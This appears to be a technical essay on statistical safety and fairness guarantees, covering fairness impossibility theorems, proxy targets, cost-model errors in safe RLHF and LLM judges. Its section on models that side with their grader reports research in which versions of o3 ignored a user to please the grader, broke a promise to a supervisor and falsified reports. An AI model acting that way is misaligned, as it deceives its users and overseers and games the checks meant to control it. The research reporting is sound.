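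In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers. With the same budget and settings, the tree search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million. At that minimum rate, random sampling would need about 1.7 million answers on average to find one.

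The lower bound holds with certainty for that prompt, those sampling settings and that definition of harm. A developer who had set a limit of one in ten million would know that the model exceeds it. But the search cannot show that a model meets a limit, because harmful answers may remain in unexplored parts of the tree. An upper bound still has to come from random sampling, and in this experiment it was 4.9 per cent, about 80,000 times the lower bound.

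## Fairness properties that cannot hold together

More data helps a tester show that a good model meets a constraint, but some constraints cannot be met together. When two groups have different base rates (the share of people who truly have the outcome), no predictor that makes mistakes can satisfy certain fairness measures at the same time.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

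Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups. Similar shares of the black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both sides' findings using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The error rates also differed at a higher cutoff for "high risk" than the one ProPublica used, which some critics thought was too low. Chouldechova traced the conflict to the difference in base rates. Within two years, 51 per cent of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants.

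### Why the error rates had to differ

The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- the base rate (p), the share of people who reoffend
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating, out of all who don't reoffend
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating.

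In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong ones is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For any tool, if two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives.

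Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rate is 50 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool rates 350 of them high risk. Those 350 are 70 per cent of its high-risk ratings, so it gives 500 such ratings and 150 are wrong. That is 30 per cent of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In the second group, the tool rates 210 of the 300 reoffenders high risk and wrongly rates 90 other people high risk, which is 12.9 per cent of the 700 who don't reoffend.

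A designer can choose which measure differs:

| Equal in both groups | Measure that differs | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 70%, FNR at 30% | FPR | 30% | 12.9% |
| PPV at 70%, FPR at 12.9% | FNR | 70% | 30% |
| FPR at 30%, FNR at 30% | PPV | 70% | 50% |

If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, the difference in base rates would still make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the tool also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

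Chouldechova also calculated how such gaps affect punishment. If judges gave three years to everyone with a high-risk rating and one year to everyone else, people in the first group who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 1.6 years, compared with about 1.26 in the other group. The difference is about four months, even though a high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups.

### The theorem on risk scores

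Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match the actual frequencies in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

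All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. With equal base rates, even giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three.

The proof needs only two equations. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. With base rates of 50 and 30 per cent,

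0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The result doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

### How far a tolerance helps

Real users rarely need exact equality, and researchers disagree about how much of the conflict remains without it.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error of 1 per cent, either the base rates differ by at most about 10.5 percentage points or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 89.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, those figures become 32 points and 68 per cent. With a 5 per cent error, the approximate theorem therefore doesn't rule out a mediocre score for groups whose base rates differ by 20 points.

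*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that the conflict weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen. The paper's general bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary tolerances, but its equation for calibrated scores gives tighter limits in specific cases. If the base rates are 50 and 30 per cent, calibration is exact and each balance condition has a tolerance of 5 points, people who reoffend must have average scores of at least 87.5 per cent in the first group and 82.5 per cent in the second. With a 10-point tolerance, these minimums fall to 75 and 65 per cent, which still requires a fairly accurate tool.

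Pleiss and colleagues concluded that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. Calibration is sometimes compatible with equalising just one error rate, but their method achieves this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with the group's base rate, which makes predictions for that group worse. Even this method failed on the COMPAS data, because matching the false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all their group's base rate.

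Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They looked for yes-or-no decisions with similar FPR, FNR and PPV across groups. When they allowed differences of up to 5 percentage points, many combinations of these rates were possible for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points. They also found decisions that met their fairness limits in 29 of the 32 combinations of prediction task and sensitive attribute they tested, using five real datasets.

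The experiment shows only that suitable decisions exist, because the optimisation program that chose whom to select had access to everyone's true outcome. A model that has to predict outcomes may not find those decisions. In a diabetes dataset where the base rates for women and men differed by 45 percentage points, the program succeeded only when it selected 5 to 10 per cent of people. When a tool selects few people, its false positive rates tend to be low in every group, which makes a fixed margin easier to meet.

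The earlier example can meet a 5-point limit too, if the tool gives fewer high-risk ratings. Suppose it rates 240 people high risk in the first group, of whom 180 reoffend, and 170 in the second, of whom 119 reoffend. The rates are then:

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 75% | 70% |
| FPR | 12% | 7.3% |
| FNR | 64% | 60.3% |

All three gaps are within 5 points, but the tool misses more than 60 per cent of reoffenders. People in the first group who would not reoffend are still about 1.6 times as likely to get a high-risk rating as their counterparts in the second. The tool meets a limit on the difference between these rates but might not meet a limit on their ratio.

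These choices explain most of the disagreement. Pleiss and colleagues required calibration across the whole range of scores, whereas Bell and colleagues required only a similar PPV at one cutoff. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) states that several measures cannot hold together in real-world settings "even to an approximation", citing work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. The 5-point example shows that this claim is too strong without a stated tolerance.

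### Applying the measures to different outputs

A designer can also avoid the conflict by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows when this is possible and achieves both with COMPAS.

The last row of the first table shows how. Both error rates are 30 per cent in each group. In the first group, 70 per cent of people rated high-risk reoffend, as do 30 per cent of the rest. In the second, these shares are 50 and about 15.5 per cent. If each person's score is the reoffending rate among people with the same group and rating, the scores are calibrated. A single cutoff of 40 per cent then reproduces the high-risk ratings, so the decisions have equal error rates in both groups.

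The theorem still holds, because the scores fail its balance conditions. People who don't reoffend have an average score of 42 per cent in the first group and about 26 per cent in the second. A high-risk rating is also less reliable in the second group, so the designer has to decide whether that matters for how the scores will be used.

Choosing between incompatible fairness properties takes more than mathematics. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) define unfairness as wrongful discrimination and argue that calibration matters in some uses but not in others. In their recommendation system example, people in one group are worse off because the scores are miscalibrated. In another, a decision-maker uses miscalibrated scores, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. This is a good reason not to demand every fairness measure by default.

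### What a guaranteed algorithm does with a conflict

If its constraints conflict, a Seldonian algorithm gives no warning and will usually return NSF. The user can't tell from an NSF result alone whether the constraints conflict or there was too little data.

A user can sometimes work out before training whether an algorithm can meet their tolerances. Suppose the base rates are again 50 and 30 per cent, and the user wants to catch at least 70 per cent of reoffenders in each group. If the available information doesn't allow a PPV above 70 per cent in the group with the lower base rate, at least one of the gaps in PPV, FPR and FNR must be about 7 points or more. A user who sets all three tolerances at 5 points will get NSF in nearly every run, however many records they collect.

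At 10 points, the arithmetic no longer rules out a model. That doesn't prove one exists, because the available information about people may not be good enough to produce one. Bell and colleagues offer a software tool for this kind of check, which a user could run before paying for more data.

Conflict and lack of data can also combine to produce NSF. If the best possible model has gaps of about 7 points, a tolerance of 10 leaves a margin of 3 points and a tolerance of 8 leaves a margin of 1. Because the data needed grow roughly with the inverse square of the margin, the tighter tolerance requires about nine times as much data. A user with a moderate dataset would get NSF at that tolerance even though a suitable model exists.

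The algorithm doesn't always return NSF when there is a conflict. Without the requirement to catch 70 per cent of reoffenders, it could return the tool that misses more than 60 per cent of them. The user should therefore set a minimum level of usefulness as well as the fairness limits.

### Fairness for a general-purpose model

Anthis and colleagues argue that even one meaningful fairness measure is intractable for a general-purpose large language model. Their three main reasons don't depend on combining the model with other systems.

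Their first reason is that developers can't hide sensitive information such as gender or nationality from the model. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but ordinary text contains many clues to such information. If a story says that Alice grew up in Portugal and had an easy time in South America, removing "Portugal" hides her origin but also removes the likely reason her time there was easy, which is that she speaks Portuguese. Models can also infer people's characteristics from their writing.

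They also argue that some fairness measures for search engines stop making sense for language models. A search engine can share attention fairly among websites by sending visitors to them, but a language model that explains how to roast coffee beans may use information from those websites without sending them any visitors.

The argument about the range of uses matters most for guarantees. Different populations and tasks call for different fairness measures and sensitive attributes. For example, gender should usually play no part in a lending decision, but it may be essential to medical advice. Removing information about gender from the whole model would make lending decisions fairer but medical advice worse.

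A model that is fair for one population can also be unfair for another. Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of job applicants with experience and 20 per cent of those without. In a town where half the men and half the women have experience, it approves 50 per cent of each. In a town where 75 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women have experience, it approves 65 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no useful model can be fair for every possible population.

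These are good reasons to doubt a single fairness guarantee for every use, although Anthis and colleagues acknowledge they didn't develop their argument mathematically. They are weaker reasons to doubt a guarantee for one use. If a company uses a language model to decide which applicants to interview, it has a defined population, a yes-or-no outcome and a list of groups from employment law. It can test whether the model selects men and women at similar rates, as with any other classifier. The model may be able to infer an applicant's gender, but the test measures its decisions directly, so the guarantee doesn't depend on hiding that information.

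The company would need a new test to use the model for promotions, or for applicants in another country. Users can ask a public chatbot for anything, so its list of uses has no obvious end. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations designed for particular contexts, which is compatible with narrow guarantees.

Chouldechova's identity applies directly to some language model safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and 2 per cent of requests in one language are malicious, compared with 0.5 per cent in another. If half of the blocked requests are malicious in each language and the filter misses 10 per cent of malicious requests, it blocks about 1.8 per cent of innocent requests in the first language and 0.45 per cent in the second, a ratio of about four. Improving the filter can reduce both rates, but the ratio will stay about the same as long as both languages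 have the same PPV and FNR.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

No general mathematical identity connects helpfulness and harmlessness, although people often describe a similar conflict between them. A model that refuses every request is harmless by most measures but useless, and a model that gives bad advice may be both unhelpful and harmful. In the comparisons of HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, the judge preferred HC-RLHF's answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

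Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a request has no answer that is both helpful and harmless. If this is true of 2 per cent of requests, a model that answers 99 per cent of all requests helpfully must give harmful answers to at least 1 per cent. To limit harmful answers to 0.5 per cent, developers would have to give up some helpfulness. The actual share of conflicting requests depends on the mix of requests and on how developers define harm.

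Better information can also reduce the conflict. A nurse and a poisoner might send the same question about a lethal dose, and a model that receives only the question has to treat them alike. If the service can verify who is a nurse, it can answer the nurse and refuse the poisoner. The conflict in the fairness theorems also comes from uncertainty, but it disappears completely only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. For helpfulness and harmlessness, developers have to measure how much of one they lose by demanding more of the other.

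### Programs that no rulebook can clear

Other impossibility results for alignment concern what a computer can decide. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before deciding whether to run it. The gatekeeper has one list of rules for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time, although the search for that evidence may never end.

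The simplest requirement is that a program must never perform a specific action. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it performs the action, but no set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

1. Take any computation and write a program that runs it, then performs the forbidden action if the computation finishes.
2. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes.
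3. A method that could confirm every safe program could therefore confirm every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out.

One such program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe only if no such number exists, as Goldbach's conjecture claims, but no one has proved the conjecture.

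It is even harder to check that a program's output does not depend on a secret, or that the program eventually answers every request. No set of rules can confirm every compliant program or every violation of either requirement. A program that has not answered yet may just be slow, and one that has answered every request so far may fail on the next.

A time limit makes these questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program until time runs out. But in the worst case, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program to the limit. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finishes early enough for the program to do this within the limit will be wrong about it.

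The gatekeeper can still be useful if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. A safety test that returns NSF similarly rejects some good models to avoid accepting bad ones.

It also helps to choose requirements that a gatekeeper can observe a program meeting. A finite log is enough to confirm that a program publishes a signed record before it acts, but a gatekeeper can't always confirm that a program never does something.

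### Comparing the impossibility results

The results rest on different assumptions, so they call for different responses.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova; Kleinberg and colleagues | Different base rates and imperfect predictions | Certain fairness measures holding together exactly | Drop or loosen a measure, or apply the measures to different outputs |
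| Pérez-Acle | Programs with no time limit, and checkable evidence for every verdict | A correct verdict on every program | Set a time limit, restrict the programs, or reject some safe ones |
| Agarwal | Unlimited inputs, and a verifier that must never certify a bad model | Formal certification of alignment over all inputs | Accept a stated probability of error |
| Anthis and colleagues | One model for every population and use | A general fairness guarantee, though they argue this without a proof | Give a separate guarantee for each use |

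Only the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues show that the requirements themselves conflict. No imperfect predictor has all the desired properties, so unlimited computing power would not help. Pérez-Acle's requirements are consistent, and infinitely many programs satisfy each of them, but the difficulty is recognising all of those programs. Pérez-Acle also discusses Panigrahy and Sharan's limit on reasoning systems that are both accurate and trusted, which is closer in form to the fairness theorems because it concerns two desirable properties together.

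A statistical guarantee avoids part of the computational problem by covering a population of programs instead of every possible one. If a company limits each program to 1,000 steps, it can run a random sample of an agent's programs and count the violations. About 3,000 runs without a violation would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.1 per cent of such programs break the rule within that limit. Without a step limit, the company could not always determine whether a program passes, because one that has not broken the rule so far might break it later.

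The difficult programs also seem to be rare unless written deliberately. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the test, an eight-step check missed 30.2 per cent and a 32-step check missed 0.2 per cent. Checks of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These programs were random sequences of simple instructions, so the results are weak evidence about code from a capable agent, which could write a program specifically to defeat the check.

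## When the measured quantity is not the intended one

The calculations so far assume that the data record what the user cares about. Often the data record a proxy instead, a measurable substitute for the intended quantity. The outcome can be a proxy, as when arrests are used to measure crime. Group membership can be one too, as when a lender guesses applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. The safety test limits the measured quantity, but its proof does not connect that quantity to the intended one.

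### Cost in place of need

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the algorithm's scores, inputs and target, and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

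The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' bias.

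The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients that each one placed above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
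| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study's better-known figure, a larger increase from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used patients' race and actual health, so it measures the size of the disparity. Changing the target alone would not increase the share as much.

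Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

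### Equal accuracy about the wrong thing

The original system could have satisfied a fairness guarantee. Suppose the hospital had required that Black and white patients with the same score have average costs within 5 per cent of each other. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, a difference of 3 per cent. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4 per cent. If those are the true averages, the system meets the limit at both points, and collecting more data would only make it more likely to pass.

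A test of selection rates would not have helped either. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the records and 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold. The algorithm therefore selected about 4.5 per cent of Black patients and 2.8 per cent of white patients, which looks favourable to Black patients if one ignores how ill they were. The system would have failed a test that compared chronic conditions at the same score, because Black patients at the threshold had 26 per cent more of them than white patients.

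*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to this example and uses a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to pick the least biased of the three targets. This check takes little effort, but it can only compare recorded outcomes. If the hospital had kept only billing data, no analysis of costs could have shown that they misrepresented need.

### Guessing which group people belong to

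Lenders often have no record of applicants' race, so they or their regulators estimate it. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40 per cent are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 1.5 to 1. If a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

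Errors in these guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose a bank approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, the groups are equal in size, and the method misclassifies a random fifth of each group as the other. The measured approval rates are then 66 and 54 per cent, so the 20-point gap appears to be 12 points.

Errors can also create an apparent disparity. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in each group, but the method classifies 200 Black applicants from wealthy, mixed neighbourhoods as white, and the bank approves 160 of them. The measured approval rates become 55 per cent for Black applicants and about 63 per cent for white applicants, although the true rate is 60 per cent for both.

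An analyst can count an applicant with an 82 per cent probability of being Black as 0.82 of a Black applicant, rather than assigning each person to one group. This gives the right answer if race is unrelated to approval among people who share a surname and neighbourhood, but such a relationship may be what the analyst is looking for.

A safer method is to calculate the range of disparities that the data allow. For example, 100 applicants might share a surname and neighbourhood, with 80 of them Black and 60 of the 100 getting loans. If all 20 of the other applicants get loans, 40 of the 80 Black applicants do too, or 50 per cent. If none of the others do, 60 of the Black applicants get loans, or 75 per cent. Adding up these extremes over all combinations of surname and neighbourhood gives a range for the overall gap, provided the census probabilities are right for this bank's applicants. The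 range is narrow only when the guesses about race are nearly certain. If 98 of the 100 applicants were Black, the range in this example would be 59 to 61 per cent. A survey in which some applicants state their race can narrow the range further.

### The margin a proxy needs

The same correction works for both kinds of proxy. Suppose the true constraint value g is never more than b above ĝ, the value calculated from the proxy. The safety test should then return a candidate only if the upper confidence bound on ĝ is at most −b.

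1. The algorithm returns a bad model only when g is above zero and U is at most −b.
2. Because g exceeds ĝ by at most b, ĝ must then be above −b.
3. So U is below ĝ, and the probability of that is at most δ.

In the bank example, the true gap is 20 points and the measured gap is 12, so b must be at least 8. With a tolerance of 15 points, an uncorrected test with enough data would pass the bank. A corrected test would usually reject it, because it requires an upper bound of 7 points or less on the measured gap.

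More data brings U closer to ĝ but does not change b. If b is as large as the tolerance, the algorithm will return NSF even for a model with a measured gap of zero. If b is an estimate that could be too low, the probability that it is too low adds to δ.

### When training exploits the errors

The value of b has to hold for the candidate model. This is difficult to ensure for a language model because training shifts its answers towards those that the proxy scores highly.

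Suppose a cost model estimates the harm in each answer, and its errors average zero on ordinary answers. The errors and the true harm are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a system draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the lowest score, that answer will on average score about 3.5 below the mean, but its true harm will be only about 1.8 below. Half of the apparent improvement is error, even though a check on ordinary answers would have found no bias.

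The appendix of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* assumes that the cost model's average squared error is at most ε on answers from a reference model, the version before further training. This gives a bound for the new model too. By a standard inequality, the average error on the new model's answers is at most

b = √(ε × C)

where C is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new model's probability squared divided by the reference model's probability. C is 1 if the models are identical and grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01. If C is 100, b is 1, which is the whole scale. HC-RLHF penalises departures from the earlier model, which tends to keep C down but does not cap it.

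HC-RLHF also uses the same cost model to define harm in the constraint, to score the safety test, and to score the separate dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues found no failures in 30 trials. Those trials therefore test the statistics rather than the cost model. If the cost model gave low scores to some kind of harmful answer, the training, the safety test and the failure count would all miss it.

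The paper's appendix notes that a model's reward can rise while its answers get worse, and its helpfulness results may include an example. When both answers counted as safe, the reward model used in training scored HC-RLHF's answer higher than Safe RLHF's 92 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. The outside judge preferred it 66 per cent of the time, excluding ties. For Llama3.2-3B the figures were closer, at 70 and 65 per cent. The prompts differed, so the gap is only a hint of the problem, but it is a good reason to check harm with something other than the cost model.

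### What zero means on the cost scale

HC-RLHF's cost model has a further problem, which would remain even if it predicted every human comparison correctly. As explained earlier, its training depends only on differences between scores. Because it always compares answers to the same prompt, the zero point can also shift by a different amount for each prompt. Let C now be the cost score, and add any number k(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x. The difference between two answers, y₁ and y₂, becomes

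(C(x, y₁) + k(x)) − (C(x, y₂) + k(x)) = C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)

so the training loss doesn't change. But the average cost over prompts rises by the average of k(x). A language model with an average cost of −1 meets a limit of zero. If k(x) is 2 for every prompt, the same language model has an average cost of 1 and breaks the limit, while both cost models fit the human judgements equally well.

Because k can differ between prompts, reading a few answers that score near zero does not establish what zero means on other prompts. A score of zero could correspond to a rude joke on one prompt and to usable instructions for a weapon on another.

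In practice the scores are not this arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled answers to 378 prompts and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30 per cent that the model scored highest. On a scale of 0 to 4, people's helpfulness ratings for the selected answers averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, the selections got worse for all six models, so the differences between prompts carried information.

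But training only on differences between answers to the same prompt loses some of it. In a matched experiment, models that also learned each prompt's average human rating selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, though they ranked slightly fewer pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (75.3 per cent instead of 76.1). Accuracy on pairs, the usual way to evaluate a reward model, is therefore a poor guide to whether an average over prompts is meaningful. These results concern helpfulness, and scores for harm may behave differently.

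A user can avoid the problem by limiting the increase in cost over an existing model on the same prompts. The k(x) terms then cancel, as they do in the loss. Like the insulin constraint, this limits how much worse things can get but doesn't measure how harmful the existing model is.

### Absolute labels

Limiting the level of harm requires someone to label individual answers as safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* adds such labels to its comparisons, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, first posted in October 2025, argues that the comparisons can still overwhelm the labels. In its example, people label two answers safe but consistently judge one slightly worse. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. If every comparison pushes the slightly worse answer's score up, as the example assumes, its best-fitting score is 0.1, which counts as unsafe because it is above zero. With only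 two answers, there is one comparison for two labels, and the same equation gives a score of about −1, which counts as safe.

The researchers trained the paper's own cost model solely on labels, using 2,500 answers marked safe or unsafe. The model scores each new answer from 0 to 1. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intention, so the scale has a definite meaning, though not one that everyone would choose.

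They then generated answers to 1,000 prompts with their own language model and with Safe RLHF's, and human experts checked the answers that each cost model had passed.

| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Harmful among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF's | 786 | 72 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 |
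| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF's | 898 | 56 |

The new cost model's main advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms. Between 6 and 9 per cent of the answers that passed were harmful, whichever cost model checked them. Results were similar on XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words. On answers from the new language model, the new cost model scored 0.96, Safe RLHF's scored 0.32, and the human verdict scored 0.92.

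The last row of the table gives a rough value for b. The new cost model flagged 102 answers, and the experts found 56 harmful ones among the rest. The measured rate is 10.2 per cent, but the true rate in this sample is between 5.6 and 15.8 per cent, depending on how many of the 102 were harmful. A safety test that used this cost model would need a margin of up to 5.6 points, plus an allowance for sampling error.

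The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about training. It shows that, with a large enough penalty, the best possible model has an average cost at most slightly above the limit. However, this is the learned cost, and the theorem includes no test on held-back data. The jailbreak results also rely on the new cost model, which classified 14 of 120 answers from the new language model as unsafe, compared with 98 from Safe RLHF's. When people compared answers to 1,172 prompts, they found the new language model's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. The new language model still has a clear lead, but a much smaller one than in the automatic scores.

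### General-purpose judges

Many evaluations use a general language model as the judge. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested two recent ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same pool of answers. The answers the models selected had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26. Random choice gave 2.83, and a perfect match with the human ratings would have given 3.73, so the judges achieved a little under half of the possible gain. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the human ratings, since only one person rated each answer.

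Even a good judge can be useless for checking a strict limit on the rate of harmful answers. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, it flags about 2.9 per cent of all answers, and most of those are harmless. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one is more dangerous, because the measured rate is then half the true rate.

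### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and aim for a high score instead of the result its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one transcript, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to ignore the user.

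A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish.

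The test used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, respectively. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

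The method also identified the right target in most tests on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is less consistent. In tests of coding style, the increase was clear on two of the four main tasks, but results on the other two were mixed. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the models that people use.

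For a guarantee, the finding means that b can grow during training even if the grader does not change. If a model optimizes for whatever the grader rewards, it is more likely to find answers the grader scores incorrectly. Adding more varied training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will do well on those too.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

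The best available remedy is to measure the judge's error on the finished model's own answers. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many automatic scores with a small random sample of human labels:

estimated harm = average automatic score + average of (human label − automatic score)

The first average covers all the answers, and the second covers the sample people labelled. If the judge is too lenient, the second average is positive and corrects for this. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, so a safety test can use it without adding a margin for the judge's errors.

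Suppose a judge flags 4 per cent of 100,000 answers. People label a random 1,000 of them and find 30 harmful answers that the judge passed and 10 harmless ones that it flagged. The judge therefore undercounted by a net 20 in 1,000, and adding those 2 points gives an estimate of 6 per cent. Its upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, assuming a roughly normal average, is about 7.0 per cent. If the 1,000 human labels alone also showed 6 per cent, their bound would be about 7.2 per cent. The 100,000 automatic scores therefore add only as much precision as about 400 extra human labels. If the judge and the people disagreed on 10 answers instead of 40, half in each direction, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about five times as many human labels.

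The gain disappears for rare harms, because this simple form of the method is no better than human labels alone once the judge disagrees with people about as often as harm occurs. A refined version gives a poor judge less weight, but it cannot find harm that both the judge and the human sample have missed. If people check 3,000 random answers that the judge passed and find nothing wrong, then by the zero-failure rule about one in 1,000 of the answers the judge passes could still be harmful.

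The labelled answers also have to come from the model under test. HC-RLHF could use this method if people labelled some of the candidate's answers to the held-back prompts. But each new candidate would need new labels, and labels that influenced the choice of candidate could not be used to test it.

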